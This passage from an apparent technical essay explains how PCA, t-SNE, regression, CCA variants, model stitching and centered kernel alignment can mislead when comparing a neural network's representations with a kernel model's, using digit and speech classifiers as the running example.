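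In practice the eigenvalues differ slightly, and these differences determine which plane PCA picks, but they may be sampling noise. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, derived a rule for when to treat two neighbouring eigenvalues as equal. The 2014 plots show 1,000 digits, and with that many samples the rule treats neighbouring eigenvalues as equal if they are less than 21% apart. Using all 10,000 test images would lower the threshold to about 8%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the rule assumes Gaussian data and ten separate clusters are not Gaussian.

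Projection can also produce clumps from states that are equally far apart. With 1,000 such states, one of the equally good planes separates two states from the rest and puts the other 998 on a single point. A clump of this kind would mix all the phones, but the blue clump belonged to one phone. The colours are therefore evidence that the kernel model gives states of that phone similar average scores. They don't show that the network fails to do this, because it may group the same states along directions outside its plotted plane.

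A direction with little variance can still matter for the task, so variance is a poor guide to how much a model relies on a feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It classified both perfectly on new data. In the last hidden layer, the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one. The imbalance came partly from the order of learning, and it shrank when the network learned the hard property first.

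### Axes and scale

Even two identical models can produce plots that look different. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so either axis may be reversed. If the two leading eigenvalues are close, a small change in the data can swap or rotate the axes. With nine nearly equal eigenvalues, the planes onto which the two models' activations are projected may overlap little. Two planes chosen at random in nine dimensions have an average overlap of 2/9, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A digit cluster that appears at the lower left of one plot and the upper right of the other is therefore not evidence that the models differ.

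How spread out the points look depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores 5, 3 and 0 from the earlier example raises the probability of "4" from 84% to 98% without changing the answer. If the scores of all images double, every point moves twice as far from the centre of the PCA plot. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the average −log p by enlarging its scores. A wider plot may therefore mean only that one model is more confident.

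Dividing each centred matrix X by the square root of the sum of its squared entries removes this effect. For the speech plots, one could then compute the share of the variance among the 1,000 class means that lies within phones. This share uses all the dimensions, and rotating or rescaling the scores doesn't change it. A smaller share for the kernel model would support the visual impression of clumps, but Lu and colleagues don't report this share.

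### What t-SNE distorts

For each point i, t-SNE computes a similarity to every other point j,

exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and divides by the sum over all j. It adjusts σᵢ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting also known as perplexity. It then moves points around in the plane until similarities computed from the flat distances match the original ones as well as possible.

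Because σᵢ adapts to the local density, dense clusters expand and sparse ones contract. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and the two appeared about the same size. They also plotted three clusters of 200 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another, and none of the perplexity values they tried reproduced the distances well.

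t-SNE also loses the strength of the separation. Adding a constant to all squared distances shrinks every similarity for point i by the same factor, which the division cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that barely separated clusters can yield exactly the same t-SNE plot as well-separated ones. They also took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Depending on the change, the plots looked completely different. The ten neat clusters in the 2014 plots therefore show that most neighbouring images share a label, which the error rates already implied.

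The 2014 argument rests on the positions of the clusters, which are the least reliable part of a t-SNE plot. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, describe these positions as almost arbitrary, depending mainly on the random starting layout. On artificial data with 15 clusters, default t-SNE preserved only 23% of each cluster's four nearest clusters, while PCA preserved all of them. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that researchers nonetheless frequently use t-SNE and the related method UMAP to judge distances between clusters.

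To guard against this randomness, Lu and colleagues used the network's finished plot as the starting layout for the kernel model's plot. Kobak and Berens use a similar technique to align plots of two data sets, and they found that optimisation preserves the overall arrangement of the starting layout. Starting this way makes the plots more likely to look alike, so the difference between the 2014 plots is somewhat more credible than one between two independent runs.

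Lu and colleagues do not report how far the clusters move between two networks trained from different random weights. One could test this by plotting the second network starting from the first network's layout. If its clusters moved as far as the kernel model's did, the movement would not be evidence of anything specific to kernels.

The plots also cannot show whether a linear transformation relates the two models. If one model's scores were the other's stretched along one direction, a matrix could convert one set into the other exactly. But the stretching would change which images are close neighbours, so t-SNE could arrange the two sets differently. Testing for a linear relation requires the scores themselves.

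### Comparing the whole cloud

The full list of eigenvalues avoids the problem of matching axes, because it doesn't change when the cloud rotates. One way to summarise it is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that the participation ratio equals n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and falls gradually as they become unequal. Nine equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 9, but if one is four times as large as the others, the ratio is 144/24 = 6.

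An alternative measure divides the eigenvalues by their sum and takes the exponential of their entropy, which gives about 7.6 in the second case. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that this measure is never smaller than the participation ratio and describes the two as broadly similar. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes neither measure. Both can show that one model concentrates its variance in fewer directions than the other, but equal values do not mean the directions are the same.

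The eigenvalues are more informative when computed separately for the class means and for the within-class part, which remains after subtracting each class's mean. The class means of two accurate classifiers may look alike simply because both must separate the classes. The within-class part can differ more. In the networks of Papyan and colleagues, it shrank towards zero in the last hidden layer. In *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, Tirer (2024) examined a fixed kernel that describes very wide networks trained in small steps. For Gaussian data, its features were no more collapsed than those of the kernel for the same networks before training. These results concern hidden features, and a kernel model's output weights could still reduce the variation in its scores.

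A joint PCA is better for plotting the two models than two separate ones. It scales the two centred score matrices to the same total variance, stacks them into one matrix with 2n rows, and computes a single set of axes. This works for pre-output activations because their columns refer to the same classes. Each image appears twice in the plot, and a line between its two points shows how differently the models score it. The plot shows only one plane, but running PCA on the difference between the two matrices finds the plane in which the models disagree most.

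Another option is to rotate one cloud onto the other before plotting, which is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let A and B be the two centred matrices, scaled so that the squared entries of each sum to 1. The task is to find the rotation or reflection Q that makes the sum of squared entries of A − BQ as small as possible. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition BᵀA = UΣVᵀ, which gives Q = UVᵀ and a remaining squared distance of

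2 − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

where the σᵢ are the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. The result is 0 if the clouds have the same shape and 2 if they have no linear correlation at all. One can then project A and BQ onto the same two axes. Because the rotation uses all the dimensions, any difference that remains in the plot is not due to separately chosen axes.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the remaining distance between two suitably normalised representations limits how much, on average, the information that decoders extract from them can differ.

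For pre-output activations, one should report the distance both with and without the rotation. A reflection can swap the columns for "3" and "8", so the distance after rotation would be zero even between a model and a copy with those two scores swapped. The distance without rotation would show that they disagree. Even with rotation, the distance stays above zero when one model's scores are just a stretched copy of the other's, because Procrustes doesn't allow stretching. Klabunde and colleagues describe linear regression as a similar approach without this restriction.

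## Can one representation be mapped linearly onto the other?

Lu and colleagues doubted that a linear transformation connects the two digit classifiers. Regression or correlation can test this on the ten pre-output activations. On the kernel model's 150,000 random features, however, most of these methods give a perfect score whatever the network has learned, because there are only 10,000 test images.

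### Linear regression

Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear regression finds the matrix B that brings YB as close as possible to X. The usual summary is the share of X's variance that the fit explains,

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. R² is 1 if every column of X is a weighted sum of columns of Y, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

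The best linear fit to X from Y is the projection of X onto the space spanned by Y's columns. If Q is a matrix of perpendicular unit columns spanning that space, the fit is QQᵀX, and R² = ‖QᵀX‖² / ‖X‖². Multiplying Y on the right by any invertible matrix doesn't change this space, so R² stays the same. Stretching X along one direction can change R², because directions in which X varies more get more weight.

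R² also depends on which representation one predicts. Suppose X has two columns with variances 9 and 1, and Y has two with variances 1 and 9. The first columns of X and Y are perfectly correlated, and no other two columns are correlated. Y explains 90% of the variance in X, but X explains only 10% of the variance in Y.

For the digit classifiers' scores, B is a 10 × 10 matrix. One could fit it on half of the test images, compute R² on the other half, and repeat with the models' roles exchanged. If an invertible linear map connects the two sets of scores, R² is 1 in both directions. A lower value would confirm the doubt, but attributing it to the kernel would again require a pair of networks as a control. Lu and colleagues report neither R², and both would probably be high because the models share labels.

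### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same result in both directions. It looks for a weighted sum of X's columns, Xw, and a weighted sum of Y's columns, Ys, that correlate as strongly as possible. Let F and G be the covariance matrices of X and Y, and let H hold the covariances between X's columns and Y's. The correlation to maximise is

ρ = wᵀHs / (√(wᵀFw) · √(sᵀGs)).

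The derivation in Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, simplifies the denominator by whitening, which rescales each representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Substituting w = F^(−1/2)u and s = G^(−1/2)v gives

ρ = uᵀMv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), with M = F^(−1/2) H G^(−1/2).

The vectors u and v that maximise this expression are the leading singular vectors of M, and the maximum is M's largest singular value. Each further pair of singular vectors gives the directions with the highest correlation possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. One singular value decomposition of M therefore finds all the pairs. Their correlations, called the canonical correlations, are the singular values ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, one for each column of the narrower representation.

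Researchers usually report the mean of the canonical correlations or of their squares. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that the mean square equals the R² from regressing a whitened version of the representation with fewer columns on the other. CCA is therefore a regression that weights all directions equally, however much each varies. In the two-column example the correlations are 1 and 0, so either mean is 0.5.

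Whitening cancels any rescaling or mixing of columns, so an invertible linear map of either representation leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. A good argument for this invariance is that replacing a layer's activations X with XA and the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W doesn't change the function the network computes.

Subtracting each row's mean from the pre-output activations makes their ten columns sum to zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Dropping one column solves this without losing information. If the network's scores are an invertible linear map of the kernel model's, the nine remaining correlations all equal 1. These correlations would not reveal swapped columns, and neither would the distance after a Procrustes rotation.

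### SVCCA

Because of the whitening, a direction with hardly any variance counts as much in the mean as the main one. In 2017 Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed removing such directions first. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each centred representation, and keep the leading directions that together explain 99% of its variance.
2. Apply CCA to the two reduced representations.
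3. Average the canonical correlations, of which there are as many as the smaller reduced representation has dimensions.

Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and used SVCCA to align a layer of 512 units. They restricted the layer's output to the leading SVCCA directions and measured accuracy without retraining. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. Reaching similar accuracy by keeping individual units took far more than 25, whether they kept random units or the most active ones. The useful directions were spread over many units. Keeping the 100 units most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping those 20 directions.

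The 25 directions the two networks shared were therefore almost enough for the task, and a plain average over 512 correlations would mostly reflect directions that hardly affect accuracy. Because both networks had the same design, we cannot tell from this experiment whether a kernel model would share those 25 directions.

Removing directions by variance risks discarding useful information. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found that the size of a principal component does not correspond directly to how much useful information it carries. In Lampinen and colleagues' small network, the hard property took up about 5% of the variance, so keeping 95% of the variance could remove it, while keeping 99% would keep most of it.

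In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three simple tasks, such as remembering three bits, and compared them using SVCCA with a threshold of about 95%. All the networks reached low error, yet SVCCA grouped them by architecture and activation function, a problem that matters more for comparing model families. A trained and an untrained network of one type could score as more alike than two trained networks of different types. The hidden units of the digit network and the cosine units of the kernel model also differ in activation function, so a low SVCCA score between them need not reflect anything they learned.

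### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions and changed the average. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. The directions that stabilised early stayed stable, and Morcos and colleagues took the rest to be mostly noise. Projection-weighted CCA therefore gives each correlation a weight,

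αᵢ = |hᵢ·x₁| + |hᵢ·x₂| + …,

where x₁, x₂, … are the columns of X and hᵢ is the i-th canonical variable of X, scaled to length 1. The similarity is the weighted mean of the ρᵢ. A direction that accounts for much of the original activations thus gets a large weight.

In a test on artificial representations made up of shared signal and unrelated noise, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the common structure as the share of noise dimensions grew. SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted mean was affected least.

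The weights come from only one of the two representations, so the result again depends on the direction of comparison. Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns the weighted mean into the R² of linear regression. The two-column example shows how far the measures can differ on the same data:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| R², predicting X from Y | 0.9 |
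| R², predicting Y from X | 0.1 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% of variance | 0 |
| Projection-weighted CCA, weights from X | 0.75 |
| Projection-weighted CCA, weights from Y | 0.25 |

The zero arises because a 90% threshold keeps only the shared column of X and only the unshared column of Y.

To test such measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. Guessing among the nine layers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was 1.4% for mean canonical correlation, 9.9% for SVCCA, 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA, 45.4% for linear regression and 99.3% for CKA, which compares Gram matrices. In transformers, where all the layers had the same width,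 the CCA-based measures did much better, with accuracies between 76% and 96%.

### When the width reaches the number of inputs

Width matters because CCA can find correlations between unrelated data. If two representations of n images are independent random numbers and the wider one has p columns, with p less than n, their mean squared canonical correlation averages p/(n − 1). With 10,000 images, this is less than 0.001 for the nine independent pre-output columns, but 0.2 for two layers of 2,000 units. It reaches 1 when p = n − 1.

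Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general result that applies to every similarity measure that stays the same under invertible linear maps. Let X and Y be n × p matrices with p ≥ n, each with linearly independent rows.

1. Add p − n rows to X so that all p rows are independent. The result, X′, is a square invertible matrix. Do the same with Y to get Y′.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. As a product of invertible matrices, A is invertible.
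3. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.

An invertible linear map A therefore turns X exactly into Y. If s is a similarity measure that such maps do not change, then s(X, Y) = s(XA, Y) = s(Y, Y). Under s, any two representations of this width are as similar as a representation is to itself. Similarly, a linear map plus a shift can turn any triangle in a plane into any other.

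The kernel model's features for the MNIST test set form a matrix with 10,000 rows, one per image, and 150,000 columns. With random frequencies and distinct images, the rows are linearly independent, so weighted sums of the columns can produce any list of 10,000 numbers. Linear regression on these features therefore fits all 2,000 units of the network's last hidden layer perfectly, and every canonical correlation is 1. The result would be the same if the network were untrained or trained on shuffled labels, or if its units' values were replaced with random numbers.

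Using more images lowers the score for unrelated data only slowly. With a million of the training images, that score would still be about 0.15, and the feature matrix would take up 600 gigabytes at four bytes per number. SVCCA's first step helps only if it leaves far fewer directions than there are images. If 5,000 directions remained, unrelated data would score about 0.5.

Fitting the regression on some images and testing it on others is better. When there are more features than images, infinitely many matrices B fit the first set perfectly, and software typically picks the smallest. Which B is smallest depends on the scale of the features, so linear maps can change the test result and the theorem does not apply. Regularised CCA similarly avoids the theorem by adding a constant to the variances before whitening. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, this method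 turns from CCA into CKA as the constant grows. They consider it less useful for exploration because the meaning of "similar" depends on the constant.

These problems don't affect the pre-output activations, which have only ten columns for 10,000 images. The two models still have to be compared at the same stage. Weighted sums of the kernel's 150,000 cosines reproduce the network's ten scores on the test images exactly, so a perfect fit to those scores would be informative if it came from the kernel model's ten learned scores, but not if it came from the kernel's features.

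Kornblith and colleagues also object to this kind of invariance even when there are plenty of inputs. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to have similar large principal components, and in linear models gradient descent learns along such components first. But CCA scores a match between small components as highly as a match between large ones.

### Model stitching

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one model can use another's representation, which correlation can't show. It passes an input through the first layers of model A, applies a linear map, and feeds the result into the remaining layers of model B. Both models stay frozen while the map is fitted. The measure of similarity is the combined model's accuracy compared with that of B alone.

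The two main ways to fit the map are direct matching and task-loss matching. Direct matching is the linear regression described above, with A's activations as predictors and B's as the target. Task-loss matching trains the map so that the combined model gives either the right answers or B's answers. Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. In one of the designs, a 20-layer residual network, task-loss matching preserved almost all of the accuracy at most layers. Direct matching did clearly worse, and accuracy collapsed at several layers.

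In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) stitched together pairs of CIFAR-10 networks trained from different starting weights. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. It also fell by at most 3 points when they stitched a network trained largely without labels to one trained with them, although the CKA between the two varied from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric measure such as CKA cannot. For example, a network trained on 10,000 images improved when Bansal and colleagues replaced its lower layers with those of a network trained on 25,000.

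They also point out that stitching isn't affected by useless features. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitch can give those columns a weight of zero. To check that the map wasn't learning the task by itself, they stitched in an untrained network, and accuracy dropped sharply, especially at the later layers.

From these results Bansal and colleagues concluded that well-trained networks have essentially the same internal representations. Later work has undermined this inference.

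### Successful stitches between unlike models

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one model to recognise background colours and another to recognise greyscale digits, which it did with 99.0% accuracy. They then stitched the colour model to the digit model's upper layers, fitting and testing the stitch on plain coloured images with no digits. The upper layers sorted the colours into the ten classes with 100% accuracy. The stitch still worked perfectly when they replaced the colour model with ten clusters of random noise, one per class.

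The argument about width suggests why. A linear map can send ten independent cluster centres to any ten targets, so a stitch trained on labels can send each cluster wherever the receiving layers produce the desired answer. The stitch needs only ten well-separated groups, regardless of what separates them. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) similarly notes that a successful map has to produce only a small set of representations sufficient for the behaviour.

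Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that task-loss matching fails an even simpler check, that each layer of a network should be most similar to itself. Task-loss matching passed for only 64% of layers in a residual network and 24% in a vision transformer, whereas direct matching, CKA and projection-weighted CCA passed every time. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failure to activations that are unlike any the receiving layers normally get but still lead to the right answers. They recommend direct matching, which can't use the labels.

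Direct matching isn't a complete solution either. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs with added pixels whose colour indicated the class, and stitched it into a model trained on the normal photographs. At the deeper layers, both direct and task-loss matching rated the two models as highly similar, even though one relied on the added pixels and the other on the objects.

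Athanasiadis and colleagues instead fit the map on generated inputs. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first model represents it almost exactly as it represents the image. They then fit the map so that the stitched model responds to these inputs as the second model does, and test it on real images. If the second model relies on features that the first one discards, it responds differently to the generated inputs than to the originals, and the fitted map fails on real images. In the experiment with coloured pixels, agreement between the stitched model and the second model quickly fell to chance. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity to check their method against, and they tested it only on image classifiers.

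For the two digit classifiers, stitching adds little to regression. A map from the kernel model's 150,000 cosines into a network layer of 2,000 units has 300 million weights, 200 times as many as the kernel model's output layer. If the map feeds the network's last hidden layer, only a linear step remains, so training the map on labels amounts to training a new kernel model. In the other direction, only the kernel model's output weights follow the map, so training it amounts to fitting a linear classifier to the network's layer. The remedy of Athanasiadis and colleagues would not help when the kernel model comes first. Only identical images have identical features under a Gaussian kernel, so the generated inputs would be near-copies of the originals.

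Mapping the network's layer directly onto the cosine features gives a simple, usable test. Because the fit and the output weights are both linear, the stitched model's scores equal those from regressing the kernel model's ten scores on the network's layer. With 2,000 predictors and 10,000 images, a perfect fit is not guaranteed, and one can check the fit on images left out of the regression.

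## How does CKA compare a network with a kernel?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well two models' similarities between pairs of inputs agree, without mapping one model onto the other. A kernel model's similarities are its Gram matrix, so CKA needs no explicit features and still works when there are more features than inputs. The meaning of the result depends on which Gram matrix represents the kernel model, because training changes the model's scores but not its kernel.

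### From two Gram matrices to one number

CKA compares two models using their Gram matrices, K and L, computed on the same n inputs in the same order. For a network layer with activations X, K is XXᵀ. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely long feature vectors, so the entries of L have to be computed with the kernel function, Lᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ), as *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) points out.

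The next step is to centre both matrices. Every entry loses the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and gains the mean of the whole matrix:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of all entries).

In matrix form this is K̃ = HKH, with H = I − J/n, where J is again a matrix of ones. This has the same effect as subtracting the average feature vector from every feature vector, even if we can't write those vectors down. Only the origin moves, so the distances between inputs stay the same, as Alvarez (2026) verifies in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*.

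Centring matters most for kernels whose values are all positive, such as the Gaussian and the Laplacian, because two such matrices can look alike just because neither has negative entries. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, give a small example of the problem. Half the points are at −1 and form one class, the other half are at +1 and form the other, and the kernel is k(x, y) = xy + 1. The kernel equals 2 for two points of the same class and 0 otherwise, so it separates the classes perfectly. The ideal similarity matrix has 1 for pairs in the same class and −1 for other pairs, but its cosine with the kernel's matrix is only 0.71. Centring turns the kernel's 2s and 0s into 1s and −1s, which raises the cosine to 1.

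The effect also appears on real data. Cortes and colleagues measured the correlation between kernels' accuracy and their alignment to the labels on five data sets. With centring, it was at least 0.94 on every data set. Without centring, it was −0.45 on one of them.

Once both matrices are centred, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products:

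HSIC(K, L) = (sum of K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (n − 1)².

*Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) as a measure of whether two sets of variables are independent. If both kernels are plain inner products, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every column of X and every column of Y. With Gaussian kernels, it also responds to nonlinear relations.

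HSIC depends on scale, since doubling all the activations of one layer multiplies it by four. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the values that the two matrices have with themselves:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, each read as one long list of numbers. It is never negative because Gram matrices are positive semidefinite, so it lies between 0 and 1. For inner products and column-centred X and Y, the formula becomes linear CKA,

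CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The two formulas give the same number but use matrices of different sizes. For 10,000 digit images, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries. For a network layer of 2,000 units, XᵀX is smaller, with 4 million entries. For the kernel model's 150,000 cosine features, XᵀX would have 22.5 billion entries, so the Gram matrix is the better choice.

Rotating or reflecting a representation doesn't change XXᵀ, so it doesn't change CKA. Reordering the units is a special case of this. Multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change CKA either, but stretching them along one direction does. Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances because training has similar ones. If a network's starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent normal numbers, rotating a layer's activations doesn't change which paths training can take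 or how likely each is, but applying an arbitrary linear map does.

If CKA also ignored separate rescaling of each unit, it would ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection. It would then give the kernel model's 150,000 features a perfect score with anything, as CCA does.

### Weighting by variance

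An example with four images shows how CKA differs from CCA, which looks for the most correlated directions regardless of their size. Suppose images 1 and 2 show the digit 4, and images 3 and 4 show the digit 9. Representation X has one column, (1, 1, −1, −1), which encodes the digit. Representation Y has that column and a second one, t times (1, −1, 1, −1), which could encode whether the pen stroke is thick or thin.

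Both columns have mean zero and are uncorrelated. XᵀY is (4, 0), XᵀX is 4, and YᵀY has 4 and 4t² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Linear CKA is therefore

16 / (4 · 4√(1 + t⁴)) = 1 / √(1 + t⁴).

| t | CCA | R², predicting Y from X | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

CCA is 1 for every t because Y always contains X's only column. CKA falls because the Gram matrices differ. In X, the similarities of image 1 to the four images are 1, 1, −1 and −1. In Y with t = 2, they are 5, −3, 3 and −5, so image 1 is now close to the 9 with the same stroke and far from the other 4. CCA or regression is therefore suited to testing whether the digit can be read off from Y, and CKA to finding out what mainly organises Y.

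Kornblith and colleagues derive a general formula for this weighting. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal component, μⱼ the same for Y, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the two components. Then

CKA = (sum of λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² over all i and j) / (√(sum of λᵢ²) · √(sum of μⱼ²)).

The mean squared canonical correlation is the unweighted sum of rᵢⱼ² divided by the number of columns in the narrower representation. CKA instead weights matches by variance, so a match between two components that each have a tenth of the largest variance counts a hundredth as much as a match between the two largest components. Linear CKA is 9/82, or about 0.11, for the pair of two-column representations from the discussion of regression, where R² was 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other.

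Strong irrelevant variation can therefore make CKA low even when one representation contains everything in the other. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding many columns of strong random noise to a copy of a k-dimensional representation lowers the CKA between original and copy to roughly √(k/n) or less, where n is the number of inputs. For nine dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.03 or less.

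Models of crystals may show a milder version of this. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a CKA below 0.4 between the final layers of a transformer-based model and those of three models that pass messages between neighbouring atoms. Yet a linear readout from the transformer predicted some properties about as well as a readout from one of the other three. Similarly, a low CKA between a network and a kernel model would not show whether both contain the information the task needs.

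A high CKA can come from similarity along only a few directions. Kornblith and colleagues compared the Gram matrices of two CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, the matrices acted alike along about ten directions, as many as there are classes.

### Scoring a kernel against the labels

CKA grew out of a method for choosing a kernel before training a model on it. In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed comparing a kernel's Gram matrix with an ideal one made from the labels. If the vector y holds labels of +1 and −1, the ideal matrix is yyᵀ, with 1 for every pair of inputs from the same class and −1 for every other pair. The alignment is the cosine between the two matrices, which simplifies to

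A = yᵀKy / (n‖K‖).

A kernel with high alignment groups the inputs by class, so even a simple classifier on top of it should do well. Cristianini and colleagues offered a proof of this. Cortes and colleagues later reported that the proof was wrong, and proved corresponding results for centred alignment.

The 2001 paper also considers adding two kernels, which resembles combining two models. Suppose both Gram matrices have the same norm, each has alignment a with the labels, and their alignment with each other is r. Their sum then has alignment a√(2/(1 + r)) with the labels. With a = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the sum's alignment is 0.69, while adding two identical kernels would leave it at 0.6. Lower agreement between the kernels helps here only because a is held fixed, and better alignment does not guarantee lower error.

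In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used the centred version to compare network layers with each other. They note that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. CKA has since become one of the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025).

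### Which Gram matrices to compare

For the digit classifiers, one can put at least three different pairs of matrices into the formula. They answer different questions.

| Gram matrices | Question |
|---|---|
| Kernel function on pixels, and a hidden layer of the network | Does the layer group images as the kernel does? |
| Pre-output activations of both models | Did the two models learn to score images alike? |
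| Either model, and the label matrix | How closely does the model group images by class? |

Because the kernel is fixed, comparing it with a hidden layer gives information only about the network. A low CKA value for the fourth hidden layer would mean that this layer groups images differently from the kernel. Attributing this difference to training also requires the layer's value before training. If the untrained layer scores 0.8 and the trained one 0.3, training has moved the network away from pixel similarity. If both score 0.3, the architecture alone could explain the low value.

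The pre-output activations have only ten columns each, so they should be compared using linear CKA after subtracting the row means. CKA does not detect swapped columns, and neither does the Procrustes distance after rotation, so a column-by-column comparison is still necessary.

The label matrix has a 1 for every pair of images of the same digit and a 0 for every other pair. Its CKA with the kernel function's Gram matrix is a ten-class version of kernel-target alignment. Computing its CKA with each of the network's layers shows how the grouping of images by class develops with depth.

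If two models both have high CKA with the labels, their CKA with each other can't be low. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between two models can't exceed the sum of their angles to the label matrix. If the pre-output activations of both models have a CKA of a with the label matrix, their CKA with each other is at least 2a² − 1. For a = 0.95, this lower bound is about 0.8, however differently the two models arrange the images within each class. For a = 0.7, the bound is slightly below zero and rules nothing out, since CKA is never negative. For accurate classifiers, the CKA of the within-class parts is therefore more informative about differences between the models.

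### How bandwidth changes the result

A Gaussian kernel's bandwidth σ decides which distances count as small. At the extremes, the result says little about whether two models agree.

If σ is much smaller than the distances between images, every image is similar only to itself, and K is close to the identity matrix. Centring turns the identity into H. The products of its entries with those of L̃ sum to the trace of L̃, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and the norm of H is √(n − 1). CKA is then

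√(participation ratio of L̃ / (n − 1)),

where the participation ratio is the measure of effective dimension introduced with PCA. A representation that separates ten classes equally and has no variation within them has a participation ratio of 9, which gives 0.03 for 10,000 images. The value depends on how many dimensions the network's layer uses and not at all on which images it groups together. If one applies a very narrow Gaussian kernel to both representations, both matrices are close to the identity, and CKA is close to 1 for any two models.

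At the other extreme, σ is much larger than the distances. The kernel value for two inputs at distance d is then approximately

exp(−d²/2σ²) ≈ 1 − d²/2σ².

Centring removes the 1 and turns the values −d²/2 into inner products of the centred inputs, and the remaining factor 1/σ² cancels when CKA normalises. A very wide Gaussian kernel on pixels therefore has nearly the same CKA with a network layer as the raw pixels do. Alvarez gives a bound on the difference that is proportional to (D/σ)², where D is the largest distance between inputs, so making the bandwidth ten times larger makes the bound a hundred times smaller.

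A kernel model with such a wide kernel can still be a nonlinear classifier, because large output weights can amplify the kernel's small nonlinear part. The kernel's Gram matrix would then look linear even though the trained model's scores were nonlinear, which is another reason to compare the pre-output activations.

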